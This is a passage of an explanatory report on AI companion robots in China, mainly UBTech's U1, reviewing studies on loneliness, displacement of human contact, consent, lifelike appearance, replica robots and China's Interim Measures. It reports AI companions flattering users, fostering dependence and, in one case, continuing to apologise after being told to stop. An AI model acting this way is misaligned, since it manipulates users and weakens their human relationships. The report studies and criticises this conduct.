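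It's harder to find out what people would have done with the time. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, the average American spent 5.5 hours a day alone in 2020, and time with friends had fallen to 20 minutes a day from an hour in 2003. Today's AI companions can't have caused that decline, because it came before them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that the number of words people speak offline each day is also falling, by about 300 each year.

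By these figures, a robot could also take up a lot of time that people now spend alone. If an American talked to a robot for an hour a day, and gave up time alone and time with friends in proportion to how much they have of each, about 56 minutes would come from television, scrolling and other things people do alone. Only three or four minutes would come from friends, but that would be about a sixth of the time the person spends with them.

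Some users take the time they spend with an AI companion from their studies rather than from friends or television. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had an AI partner as young adults. One had skipped classes to chat with her companion, and another said his had kept him from his schoolwork. This harms the user, but it isn't what critics mean by displacement, which is time taken from other people.

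### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI displaces by having people stop using it. The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans, all of whom used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They used a browser extension to block 36 AI sites.

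People who took the two-week break from AI reported seeing more people in person and feeling slightly less lonely. Their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than in the one-day group, enough to leave the average person less lonely than about 54% of that group instead of 50%. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. They worked about as much as before.

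The result is surprising because 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. AI seems to have taken over small requests that people used to make of each other. During the break, some participants asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues. Still, 42% of participants' comments about their social lives described little or no change.

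This supports the displacement argument, but perhaps not its claim about lost hours. The people who used ChatGPT most each day did not gain most from giving it up, as they should have if lost hours were the problem. People who had used it for more months or years gained more. So a machine may weaken a relationship by removing the reasons to get in touch, even if it takes up little time. A mother who used to ring her daughter to ask about a recipe loses that call if she asks a robot instead.

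The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers paid people $80 for completing the two-week break, and participants knew they had given up AI, so some may have gone out more because they thought that was the point. Also, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The experiment is also very different from giving a companion to someone without friends, because it took an assistant away from people who had friends to ask.

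### Do isolated people seek out AI?

As with loneliness, a survey that finds AI users seeing fewer people doesn't show which came first.

The year-long survey of Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* doesn't solve this problem. In its second round, people who used their companions more also spent less time with others in person, though the link was weak (a standardised coefficient of about −0.15, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The survey measured in-person time only in that round, so it can't show that this time had fallen.

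Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, could better tell whether chatbot use or loneliness came first, because they surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times in a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they used chatbots socially, which could mean asking for advice about a life decision as well as seeking company.

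People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey used chatbots more four months later. More chatbot use also predicted more emotional isolation in the following survey. If both links are causal, isolation and chatbot use could reinforce each other. But the researchers measured emotional isolation with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still turned to chatbots, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection.

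Critics of the U1 worry about connection, so that last finding is some evidence against their view, though the study could have missed a small effect. Folk and Dunn also urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

Experiments haven't settled the question. Fang and colleagues found that heavier ChatGPT users socialised slightly less, but participants chose how long to use it, so the extra use may not have caused the difference. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* criticises the strongest studies on whether AI replaces human company, a four-week trial and a 12-month survey, for not comparing AI with anything else.

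Some of the young adults who spoke to Chen and Hiniker used AI more when they were lonelier. One woman started an AI romance after a breakup, spent more time with friends as she recovered, and deleted the app about two months later. A man went back to his AI partners after about a year away because he was lonely, and thought he would need them less if he had a more active social life.

Researchers in all these studies questioned only the users, so the results leave out the effects on the other person in the relationship. *Living with AI Companions* points out that when a user gives time to an AI, friends and family lose company too. For example, an old man whose son chats to a robot instead of phoning him gets fewer calls, although he never bought a robot himself.

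### A partner who always gives in

The second argument would apply even if the robot took no time from anyone. Bai Huiren, a philosopher at Zhejiang University, made this argument to 顾. He thinks that if people form close relationships with companion robots on a large scale, they may easily mistake compliance for ideal intimacy and then lose the ability to handle differences and conflict in real relationships. "We save ourselves quarrels and misunderstandings," he said, but lose the chance to grow. The Weibo user who wrote about people leaving at the first sign of friction had a similar worry.

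Bai is right only if the robot gives way nearly all the time and its owner comes to believe that a loving partner does the same. The owner must then become less able, or at least less willing, to work through a disagreement with a person, to the point that human relationships break down or never start.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also notes that users can end a relationship with an AI companion whenever they like, rewind it to an earlier state or change the companion's memories, which few human partners would put up with. Dong Chenyu, who teaches journalism at Renmin University, says in Beijing Youth Daily's *虚拟恋人是慰藉还是陷阱* (2026) that ignoring a virtual partner for a week has no consequences, while anyone who did this to a human partner without a reason would be in trouble. These arguments about how bad habits might form are plausible, but they aren't evidence that the habits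 do form.

AI partners don't always give way. Thirteen of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study had had conflicts with theirs. Seven had broken up with their AI partners, and five of them went back. But many of the conflicts were poor preparation for marriage, because they were about lost memories or a software update that had made the partner refuse intimate talk. In a more familiar conflict, a woman who was angry with her AI told it she was going to bed and said goodnight, and she was even more upset when it simply said goodnight back.

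A company also has a commercial reason to build a companion that agrees with its owner, because a robot that argued back would probably be harder to sell, even though it might be better for the owner. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

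### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the best test so far of how constant agreement from a chatbot affects people. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed 12 personal matters with it over three weeks.

People who used the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seemed to partly explain their lower satisfaction, perhaps because friends and family looked worse by comparison.

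In a shorter experiment, 592 people talked to a chatbot about a personal problem and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the agreeable version expected to need more effort to make that person understand. They also felt less need to talk about the problem further.

These results support the part of Bai's argument about ideals, but the effects are small. The researchers also chose topics where easy agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship, so ordinary conversation might have less effect. But three weeks is short compared with the years a U1 might spend in someone's home.

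There is much less evidence that people lose the ability to handle conflict. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or see that person's side less. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), however, cites research in which flattery from AI reduced people's sense of their own responsibility in a conflict and their willingness to repair the relationship. Neither result shows how people behave in a real argument. Researchers could study this by watching couples discuss a disagreement before and after one partner has spent several months with an AI companion.

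Giving an AI companion a body might strengthen its effects on users. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which companions were good for users' mental health but potentially bad for their offline relationships. Both effects were stronger when the companion appeared through augmented reality, which adds a digital figure to the user's view of the room, than when it used only text. A life-size robot has even more presence, but the study didn't include one.

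### Practice for real conversations

The opposite view is that practising with a machine can help people relate better to each other. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of teenagers in which 18% used AI companions to practise social interaction.

*From Content to Strategy* (2026) describes interviews with people who asked AI how to handle their relationships. Half said the advice really helped. A man called Jimmy repeatedly asked what to do next with a woman he liked. They are now dating, and he credits the AI. People who found the advice helpful also tended to use AI less over time, because they could now communicate well on their own. The lost-skill argument predicts the opposite. But Jimmy was trying to get closer to a particular person, whereas a U1 owner may be trying to avoid having to get close to anyone.

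Chen and Hiniker found both effects in their small group. One woman described her AI romance as a trial run. Her companion gave her pep talks the summer before college, and she then made friends she might have felt too awkward to approach. Another learned to tell a boyfriend straight away when he upset her, so she wouldn't explode later. But the AI relationships left participants less interested in romance with people, and some developed unrealistic expectations of a future partner.

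Higher expectations can be good for people. One man's previous girlfriend hadn't liked him talking to anyone, while his AI companion encouraged him to get on with his life. If he now avoids controlling partners, he is better off, even if that keeps him single for longer. A study that measured harm only by how many users were in a relationship would count him as harmed.

The volunteers described their own improvement, and no one checked with their friends or partners. A shy person can learn to start a conversation by practicing with a machine that always responds warmly, but probably needs a partner who sometimes says no to learn to accept refusal.

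### Ding Yu's four virtual partners

The sociologist Ding Yu of Sun Yat-sen University is more hopeful about virtual partners than Bai is about robots, though she studied games and chat programs, not robots. For her 2026 book *虚拟恋人* ("Virtual Lovers"), she did more than four years of fieldwork, interviewed 55 people and analysed 21,749 questionnaires, according to Beijing Youth Daily. She also had four virtual partners: one from Replika, two characters in otome games, and one she created on Doubao.

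In *4个虚拟伴侣，让这位社会学家重新思考亲密关系*, an interview with 彭 (2026), Ding argues that virtual partners reflect a wish for respect, equality and fair treatment. Her best example is a scene in the game *Love and Deepspace*. The heroine has waited a long time at the hospital where Li Shen works as a surgeon, and he glances at her once as he hurries to the operating theatre. Many players loved the scene, and some wrote that they were glad he hadn't stopped work for her.

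The scene doesn't fit Bai's argument well, since these players admired a man who did not drop everything for them. But scriptwriters decided what Li Shen would do, while Ding's Doubao boyfriend had no such script. When she mentioned that they hadn't talked for a while, it blamed itself and called itself unworthy, and it kept apologising after she told it to stop. The U1 also uses a language model to reply, so it may behave more like the Doubao boyfriend than like Li Shen.

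Ding says many of the players she interviewed started just to pass the time, and she rejects the idea that players are running away from failed relationships. She accepts that some then decide they don't need a human partner. Others, like Ding herself, have both a human partner and a virtual one. Her husband, a doctor, leaves home soon after six in the morning and often returns after eight at night. One man she interviewed took up an otome game to find out what his girlfriend saw in a character, and learned from it how to respond to a woman's smaller needs.

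The questionnaire was large, but it can't show how virtual partners affect people. Ding and her students ran it in 2022, asking unmarried people born between 1990 and 2005 for their views on love, marriage and children. Of those who answered, 35.9% were willing to marry, 46.4% would let things take their course and 17.7% were unwilling. About 29% had never been in a relationship. Respondents cared less than earlier generations about a partner's job, looks and family background, and more about compatibility.

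So many young people were unenthusiastic about marriage before today's AI companions became popular, although otome games already had millions of players. The questionnaire was online, so these percentages may not apply to young people in general.

### Liu Qing's objection

Liu Qing, a philosopher at East China Normal University, read the book and told Ding that virtual partners are too good. He thinks they may amount to "emotional slaves", made to be exactly what the user wants and unable to resist.

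Liu argues that people learn from each other's resistance. They can't learn equality without someone of equal standing, or grow without meeting someone different from themselves. They don't need to be patient or listen carefully when every reply is agreeable. He also argues that loyalty is a virtue only if betrayal is possible. On this view, UBTech's promise that the U1 will never betray its owner doesn't describe loyalty, because the robot has no choice.

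Ding replies from her experience as a woman, a player and a mother. She does most of the work of running her home, so a partner who always has time for her shows her what is missing. Real relationships are often unequal too, and a woman who notices this may start asking for more.

Both can be right. People can learn what respect looks like from a novel, even though its hero can't leave them, but to learn to show respect they need another person who can object. The man who played his girlfriend's game learned both, because he could practice with her. Someone who lives alone with a U1 may have no one to practice with. Liu's objection is therefore strongest for people without close human relationships, the group UBTech most wants to reach.

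### The 47% claim

Chinese commentary on companion robots has repeated a claim that people's willingness to socialise fell by 47%, attributing the finding to Yu Nakamura, said to be a professor at the University of Tokyo. No published study seems to match that name, university and result, so the figure deserves no weight unless one is found.

A 47% fall in willingness to socialise would also be much larger than the effects in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. In that study, satisfaction with social interactions was about 3% lower with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one, and time spent with others was practically the same. Supporting the 47% figure would require a clear definition of willingness to socialise and a comparison group, and the claim as repeated includes neither.

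Chiba University did publish a Japanese survey of AI companion users (千葉大学, 2026). The users were slightly happier and more satisfied with their lives than other people, and had a slightly stronger sense of purpose. The link may have been strongest among people with a moderate amount of contact with friends. The survey doesn't show that the companions made anyone happier. It also didn't measure willingness to socialise, so it neither supports nor refutes the 47% claim.

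### Could robots reduce marriages or births?

For now, there are far too few robots to have a measurable effect on the number of marriages in China. UBTech expects to deliver at most 2,000 U1s in 2026. If each one prevented a marriage, China would lose about one marriage for every 3,400 it registered in 2025. The actual loss would be much smaller, since most owners wouldn't have married that year anyway and 400 of the robots are meant for a car dealer.

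The declines also began years before ChatGPT or the U1 existed. Marriages in China peaked in 2013, and births have mostly fallen since 2016. The number of marriages now changes by hundreds of thousands from year to year, which would hide any effect of a few thousand robots.

Phone companions could matter more than robots because many more people use them. As a made-up example, suppose 10 million unmarried adults in China had an AI partner and 8% of them would normally marry in a given year. If the AI kept one in ten of those from marrying that year, there would be at most 80,000 fewer marriages, or 1.2% of the 2025 total. That would be a real social change, but very hard to detect in the national figures.

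AI partners might not reduce marriages. *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which virtual romance could either lower or raise people's intention to marry, depending on the psychological process involved. Intentions also only weakly predict whether people marry.

Many people with AI companions also have human partners. In the first survey for *Living with AI Companions*, 59% of the Character.AI users were in a romantic relationship. Chen and Hiniker cite an American survey of 18- to 30-year-olds in which about 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to an AI that played a romantic partner. Dong likewise rejects the simple claim that people stop dating because they have a virtual lover. Some people with AI companions may be less happy with their human partners as a result, but a count of marriages wouldn't show that.

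Any effect on births would be even harder to detect. Most couples in China marry before having children, so births would probably fall a year or more after marriages did. By then, changes in housing costs, jobs or childcare could easily have had a larger effect.

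## Does it matter that the robot looks like an attractive man or woman?

Most of the companions in these studies were text or a voice on a screen, but a robot's maker has to choose how it looks. UBTech made versions of the U1 that look like a handsome man and a beautiful woman, then said it wasn't selling boyfriends or girlfriends, which many people found hard to believe. It's also unclear whether a companion needs a human body.

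### Ling Ye and Xiaoyou

The male character is Ling Ye and the female one is Xiaoyou. Nix and Una, the names of the Pro versions, are presumably their English names. In UBTech's promotional material, Ling Ye is a tall man in a suit who closely resembles the hero of an otome game. Xiaoyou's make-up changes as a make-up artist works on her, and she looks flawless from every angle, according to 三伏 (2026). *第一批性爱机器人，满足了谁？* ("Whom have the first sex robots satisfied?"), the essay in which 三伏 describes her, discusses the U1 alongside robots made openly for sex. Li and Chen report for Reuters that the full-size robots have visible pores, blood vessels and fingerprints.

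People on Chinese social media were soon discussing "cyber boyfriends" and "cyber girlfriends", but the real robots drew ruder comparisons. When several Ling Ye robots filed across the stage, 三伏 thought the game hero looked like a paper effigy burned at funerals, with a failed hair transplant.

A reporter at the launch asked whether the robots would offer romantic services and whether they were waterproof. UBTech replied that the robots were for emotional companionship, a use it said national policy encourages, and were "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners", according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026).

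Critics could point to a lot that doesn't fit this statement. UBTech modelled one robot on a type of game character designed to court the player. Michael Tam promised loyalty at the launch and also called love the world's eternal antidote. Only adults may buy or use a U1, which seems an odd rule if the robot is meant to be a friendly listener.

The adults-only rule is weaker evidence of the robot's purpose than it looks. China's Interim Measures forbid virtual partners and relatives for minors, so selling only to adults is a simple way to comply. Some of the uses UBTech lists also fit the design reasonably well. A hotel, for example, might want a good-looking receptionist. It's harder to see why elder care or psychological support would need a robot that looks like a male game character, though older people may also enjoy a handsome face.

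James Zhou's denial was narrower than the company's. He said his robots would differ from sex robots by having more complex movements, interaction and facial expressions, and that he didn't want to make merely a sex robot. This could mean that the U1 has nothing to do with sex, or only that it does more than a sex robot.

We can't tell from the label "emotional companion" whether the U1 is meant for romance or sex, because companies with a background in sex products use similar labels. The Chinese doll maker Jinsan calls its new lifelike robot an "emotional robot", and the American company Realbotix now sells "social robots". When reporters asked about Realbotix's past, its founder answered that users decide what the robots are for. The statement about boyfriends and girlfriends doesn't mean much if the U1 flirts back, so UBTech could clear up much of the doubt by publishing how the robot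 replies when its owner flirts with it or says "I love you".

### Does company need a human form?

Bai Huiren, the philosopher who worries about compliant robots, points out that pets and plants comfort people too. This suggests that a robot doesn't need humanlike details such as fingerprints to be comforting.

Some young people in China already get this kind of comfort from machines. A woman called Zhang carries a furry robot the size of a rugby ball in a sling and has bought it a dog's winter coat. In The Standard's *Chinese youths find emotional relief in AI pets*, she says it plays the same role as human friends and makes her feel needed. The robot retails for up to 1,400 yuan, and a U1 Lite costs about 85 times as much.

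Makers of such robots agree with her. Zhao Wenxuan, whose company makes a 65-centimetre plush robot called Bubbo, told Beijing Youth Daily for *有分寸感不过度打扰 AI“萌宠”主打陪伴* (2026) that "cute" wins more trust at home than "human-like". He thinks old people open up more easily to a robot that isn't shaped like a person. He has a commercial interest in this view, but research described in *Pleased to meet you* (Stock, 2023) gives it some independent support, finding that people see animal-shaped robots as the warmest and friendliest kind.

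A trial in Hangzhou put two robots that look nothing like people into the homes of 30 older households, most of them people living alone or couples whose children had left. One is a white mechanical arm, less than 40 centimetres tall, that plays chess. The other looks a bit like a small dog and is meant for conversation and stories. After a month, researchers asked the old people whether they would rather think of the machine as a household appliance or as a partner with some ideas of its own. Most chose the partner, according to *潮声丨和机器人做三年“室友”* (张 and 陈, 2026). One man who plays several games a day said he would probably miss the robots if someone took them away.

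The chess arm was also more popular than the dog in many homes, although the dog was designed for emotional company. Some owners used the dog less because it was too quiet and misunderstood strong accents. For these people, a clear voice and something to do together seem to have mattered more than a friendly shape. The trial doesn't include a human-looking robot, and people who have just received free equipment may praise it out of politeness. But the researchers plan to follow the households for three years, long enough for the novelty to wear off.

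The case for a human shape rests on expression, touch and presence. People learn to read faces as babies, so they can recognize a worried look on a robot's face, while the owner of a furry, ball-shaped robot has to guess what its squeaks mean. A human-sized robot hand can hold a person's hand. A figure in the next chair may also make a room feel less empty than a voice from a phone does. But people readily attribute human qualities to things that aren't human, a tendency Nyholm (2023) discusses in *Social Robots and Society*. If they do this even with a robotic arm that plays chess, a robot may need very little human likeness to seem like company.

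### A week with a desk robot

Li and Xu (2026), two communication researchers at the University of Florida, studied what people feel is missing from a robot's company. They lent a desk robot called Eilik for seven days to 20 students (15 women and five men, aged 18 to 25). Eilik is about 13 centimetres tall, with a head, two arms and a screen for a face. It can appear neutral, happy, angry or upset, and it is programmed with a few short phrases. It trembles when someone picks it up. The students wrote diary entries on the second, fourth and sixth days, and each gave an interview of about 45 minutes to an hour at the end.

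They described four things that they valued in human company and missed in Eilik:

- shared experiences, including a shared past
- emotional and practical support
- effort from both sides
- unpredictability

Most of the students lost interest during the week as the robot became predictable. One complained that however much love he gave it, it was a blank slate when he turned it back on. Another said that a friend might hurt her but she would grow from it, whereas "this robot will not make me more emotionally mature".

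Still, many of them liked having it around. One said it was like having somebody in the room while she worked, and another found its lifelike manner comforting when she was lonely. Several enjoyed complaining to something that couldn't be hurt. One liked not having to make herself presentable for it.

Many of the students also used Eilik to have fun with other people. One took it to a community dinner, where people came over to play with it. Another student and a friend noticed that it looked like their friend Richie when it raised its arms, so the student renamed it Rick as a private joke. Owners seem unlikely to use a U1 Pro this way. The robot is too heavy to bring to dinner, and an owner might be embarrassed to tell friends about it because it looks like a partner. An owner who hides the robot may also have a reason to invite fewer people home.

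The study can't show how well a U1 would do, because it covered only twenty paid students for a week, and Eilik can't hold a conversation or remember much. The U1's memory is supposed to fix the blank-slate problem, and its language model should make it less repetitive. But none of the four things on the students' list depends on good looks. *The benefits and drawbacks of human-robot companionship*, by Li and Xu at the University of Florida, defines companionship partly by a shared past and a possible future together, and a new U1 has no past with its owner, however attractive it is.

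### Almost human

Chen Bai blamed the discomfort at the launch on the uncanny valley, an idea the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori expected people to like robots more as they looked more human, until the robots became nearly human. At that point, small faults would make a robot look like a corpse, and people would like it much less. Their liking would recover only when the likeness was almost perfect. He thought the drop would be larger for robots that move.

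Experiments partly support him. In 2016, the American researchers Maya Mathur and David Reichling had people rate pictures of 80 real robot faces and found that liking dipped for faces that were almost human but not quite. The dip also affected how much people trusted the robots in a game with money. Earlier experiments, many using artificially blended pictures, had given inconsistent results. Looking at a picture is also a poor substitute for living with a robot, and nobody appears to have tested the U1.

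One common explanation is a mismatch between parts, such as human skin with a machine's movements. Yang Konghua, whose company makes robot faces, gave a Hangzhou newspaper a similar explanation. In 翁 (2026), *什么样的机器人会成为人类未来的好伙伴？*, he says the effect appears as soon as the lips and eyes don't match the speech, and that his company has cut the delay to under 10 milliseconds. UBTech advertises a delay of 20 milliseconds, but Huxiu still noticed that the lips were slightly out of sync.

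Mori's theory would explain why people objected so strongly to the robots on the catwalk. They had near-human faces and a plainly mechanical walk, which the theory suggests is about the worst combination. A Pro sitting in a chair might be less disturbing than an Ultra that costs five times as much. Even a still robot can be unsettling, though. Someone who shook hands with a U1 said its skin sprang back like a person's but was slightly cool, and described feeling something between wonder and unease.

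Owners may get used to the face after a few weeks. If they don't, the face, which is the most expensive part of the robot, will make it a worse companion. Mori advised designers to stop short of the uncanny valley and build likeable robots that are obviously not human, which is roughly what the makers of plush robots are doing.

### A partner who can't refuse

Critics also worry about what owners may learn from a partner they can buy. Any agreeable chatbot raises the concern about compliance, but a robot with a body also raises the question of consent. Unlike a person, who can pull their hand away, a U1 Pro can't even walk out of the room. It also doesn't want anything, so an owner can touch it whenever he likes without ever having to notice whether the touch is welcome.

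Ma Zhonghong argues in *人工智能与性别伦理* ("Artificial intelligence and gender ethics") that new technology can reinforce an old pattern in which men act and women are objects. Some of the public reaction fits that pattern. Under articles about sex robots and the U1, 三伏 found many comments about bride prices, childbirth and married life from people who hoped for a girlfriend who was always online, obedient and never critical. They were disappointed by the price of 880,000 yuan. Makers of sex robots have also often started with female models. The Chinese start-up Somnia Lab says its female robot is about to go on sale and its male one should follow in 2027.

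The same essay describes an earlier American sex robot, Harmony. When its inventor asked whether it would like to walk, it replied that it wanted nothing except him. The reply is an extreme version of the lesson critics fear, but one line from a demonstration isn't evidence that anyone learned it.

One reply is that the U1 comes in both sexes, and a woman who buys the male Ling Ye is hardly treating women as objects. Women are prominent among the people interested in the robot. They include Bantang, who plays otome games and has paid a deposit, and the Xiaohongshu user who liked the idea of a loyal companion. Ma likewise thinks that digital youth culture is disrupting the old pattern as well as repeating it.

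This reply answers the charge that the U1 is only a male fantasy, but not the objection about consent, because women can get used to a male robot that never refuses just as men can get used to a female one. Two interested women also aren't enough to show who the buyers are. The June reservations would show which body was more popular, but UBTech doesn't appear to have published the split. Even the split wouldn't show the buyers' sex, since some men may have chosen Ling Ye.

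There is almost no evidence that a lifelike robot changes how owners treat men or women. Still, it might help if UBTech programmed the robot to say that it doesn't like something, and to stop responding until the owner stops. Regulators have so far focused on the owner's consent. A draft standard that China proposed in early December would require the user's active consent to "intimate" contact, according to The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026). That would protect the owner from the robot, but it wouldn't give the owner practice in asking for consent.

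### Does a robot count as cheating?

On 7 August, the video channel 赛博对话 ("Cyber Dialogue") posted a clip on Sina, *当机器人伴侣成为现实…* (2026), in which a host asks guests whether having a robot as well as a partner is infidelity. In the post, the channel asks viewers whether they see it as a new form of company or an emotional betrayal.

One could argue that the robot's looks don't matter because it is only a tool. 徐 (2024), in *性爱工具而非完美伴侣* ("Sexual tools rather than perfect partners"), discusses a Confucian argument that a sex robot neither can nor should be a perfect partner. He then asks whether Confucians could accept a couple using one only as a tool. If they could, the robot would be a private matter for the couple. This argument fits the U1 poorly, because people don't usually confide in a tool, and UBTech sells the U1 as a character that remembers its owner and grows closer over time.

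In *关于爱情叙事，AI是缺席的* (2026), the philosopher Wang Xiaowei gives another reason for saying no. He doubts that a bond with an AI is love yet. He compares the AI to a foreign son-in-law who has studied every Chinese New Year custom and performs them correctly. People respect him, but the festival isn't his in the way it belongs to a child who grew up with it. Similarly, an AI could copy every step of a courtship without having taken part in the tradition that gives those steps their meaning.

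Wang may be right about the robot, but a jealous wife is more likely to care about how her husband behaves. If he tells the robot what he no longer tells her, she has lost some of her closeness with him, whether or not the robot loves him back. She may also mind that he spent 169,800 yuan of their savings on it.

The most sensible questions seem to be what the couple agreed to and whether one of them is hiding something. A human-sized robot would be harder to hide than an app. Ding Yu has had four virtual partners while married and talks about them openly, but another couple could reasonably decide that even one is too many.

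### A warning from a competitor

Robot makers also disagree about whether this is a good business. Li Qingdu runs DroidUp, a Shanghai company that makes a lifelike humanoid called Moya. Three days after the U1's launch, he warned that emotional companionship for adults could involve companies in quite complicated ethical problems. He said the market looked promising but carried many risks and controversies in China (Hu, 2026, *DroidUp CEO Warns of Ethical Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots*).

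Like other industry insiders, Li thinks companionship is an easier use for today's robots than factory work. Factory clients look closely at the return on their money, while lonely buyers don't. If Li is right, more companies will try selling companion robots before anyone knows how the robots affect their owners.

Li says DroidUp aims Moya mainly at businesses, for high-end reception, health-care companionship, education and entertainment, and has more than a thousand orders. His warning therefore favours his own company's strategy over a rival's. It also seems inconsistent with some of Moya's publicity. eWeek's *China’s $170K ‘Social Companion’ Robot Draws Awe, Unease Worldwide* describes separate DroidUp marketing for a customisable "robot girlfriend" with silicone skin and a choice of body shapes. DroidUp, like UBTech, describes its robot differently to different audiences. Li may have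 changed his mind, or he may have learned about the complications at first hand.

### A hundred copies of real people

Ling Ye and Xiaoyou are invented, but at the launch UBTECH also promised to donate 100 customised U1s in 2026 that would copy the faces and voices of "designated individuals". The recipients would be vulnerable people, including old people living alone, families in difficulty and children growing up apart from one or both parents. The gift is substantial, since 100 Pros would cost about 17 million yuan at the list price.

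UBTech's release does not specify who the designated individuals would be. The obvious person to copy for a widow is her husband, and for a child, a parent who has died or works in a distant city.

A robot made to resemble someone who has died could give real comfort. Many bereaved people keep a voice message for years to hear the voice again. A robot could say good morning in that voice, and a widow might sleep better even though she knows it isn't her husband. Some people never got to say goodbye or sorry, and saying it to a likeness might help them.

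But a recording contains only what the man said, whereas a language model makes up new sentences. The robot might forgive her for something he never forgave, or describe a holiday that never happened. Over time she could struggle to remember which words were his. The copy might also keep her from getting used to his absence, especially if she talks to it every evening instead of seeing friends. eWeek's *China’s UBTECH Launches Humanlike U1 Robots, Surpasses 13,000 Orders* (2026) warns that relying on an "identity-replicated machine" could stunt human relationships and trap vulnerable people in a simulated bubble. It offers no evidence for this, and there seems to be no trial of a lifelike robot copy of a dead relative.

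A robot made to look like a dead husband carries two further risks. His family knows his face so well that they will notice faults a stranger would miss, so the uncanny valley effect may be strongest for them. And if the robot breaks down or UBTech ends the service, his widow may feel that she has lost him again.

The plan for children is the hardest to defend. UBTech allows only adults to use the U1, and the Interim Measures, which took effect two weeks after the announcement, forbid offering virtual relatives to minors. A robot copy of a child's mother seems very much like a virtual relative. If the mother is alive, a train ticket or regular video calls would give the child more contact with her for far less money.

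Several people may have a claim to be asked before anyone makes a copy:

- **The person copied.** A living parent can agree or refuse. A dead husband can't, unless he left instructions, and agreeing to a photograph was not agreeing to a talking robot.
- **The rest of the family.** A widow may want the robot while her children can't bear to see it. China's Civil Code lets a spouse, children and parents act if someone misuses a dead person's likeness, but it doesn't tell them how to settle a disagreement like this.
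- **The person who receives it.** Someone with dementia might take the copy for the real man, and could hardly be said to have agreed to that.

UBTech mentions no consent terms in its release. Consent matters beyond the 100 donated robots, because UWORLD also advertises copies of real people to paying customers. A customer could ask for a copy of a former girlfriend, a colleague or a singer, who would probably object. China has drafted rules on digital virtual humans, which the law firm Han Kun describes in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) as a bridge between chat programs and robots with bodies. Until UBTech explains its terms, a safe minimum would be written permission for this purpose, given by the person copied while alive, with the right to withdraw it.

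## How have regulators, the industry and UBTech responded?

Five Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, before anyone could reserve a U1. The measures include a rule against AI that damages its users' relationships, and they took effect on 15 July, two weeks after the robot's launch. They very probably apply to the U1, but an inspector would find it hard to prove the harm that critics fear most. The industry's appeal and UBTech's promises mostly address other issues, such as privacy.

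### What the Interim Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the rules with the departments for economic planning, industry, policing and market regulation. The rules cover AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. Tools for customer service, question answering, work assistance, teaching and research are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

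The table gives the articles that matter most for the U1, based on the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text (2026). The examples are invented.

| Article | Rule | Example for a U1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8, item 5 | No excessive flattery, inducing of emotional dependence or addiction, or damage to users' real relationships | The robot may not run down its owner's friends to keep her attention |
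| 8, item 6 | No emotional manipulation that leads users to unreasonable decisions against their interests | It may not sulk until she pays for an upgrade |
| 10 | Replacing social contact, controlling users' minds and inducing addiction may not be goals of the service | UBTech may not train it to keep her at home |
| 13 | The provider must step in and alert a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life is clearly in danger | Someone must hear about it if she talks of suicide |
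| 14 | No virtual partners or relatives for minors | It may not play a child's absent mother |
| 18 | Users must know they are dealing with AI, and get a reminder of the time after every two hours of continuous use | It can give the reminder aloud |
| 19 | The service must stop promptly when the user asks, without trying to keep them talking | It may not plead after she tells it to switch off |

The wording of item 5 leaves unclear whether regulators must show both dependence and damaged relationships before they can act. In the Chinese text, which Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) reproduces, only a comma separates the two. City-Yuwa's translation uses "and", whereas Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* uses "or". If "or" is right, regulators could act against a robot that makes its owners dependent even if those owners still see their friends every week.

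The rules still allow adults to have virtual partners, so an adult may own a robot boyfriend, provided that the company doesn't use it to make the owner dependent. Sexual talk is riskier for UBTech because, as Hu notes, the rules also ban obscene and pornographic content. That may be another reason why the company stresses that it doesn't sell boyfriends.

### What changed from the draft

The regulator had published a draft on 27 December 2025 and taken comments until 25 January. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the rules' effect would depend on whether they covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version is narrower because it adds the word "continuing" to the definition and lists the exempt services.

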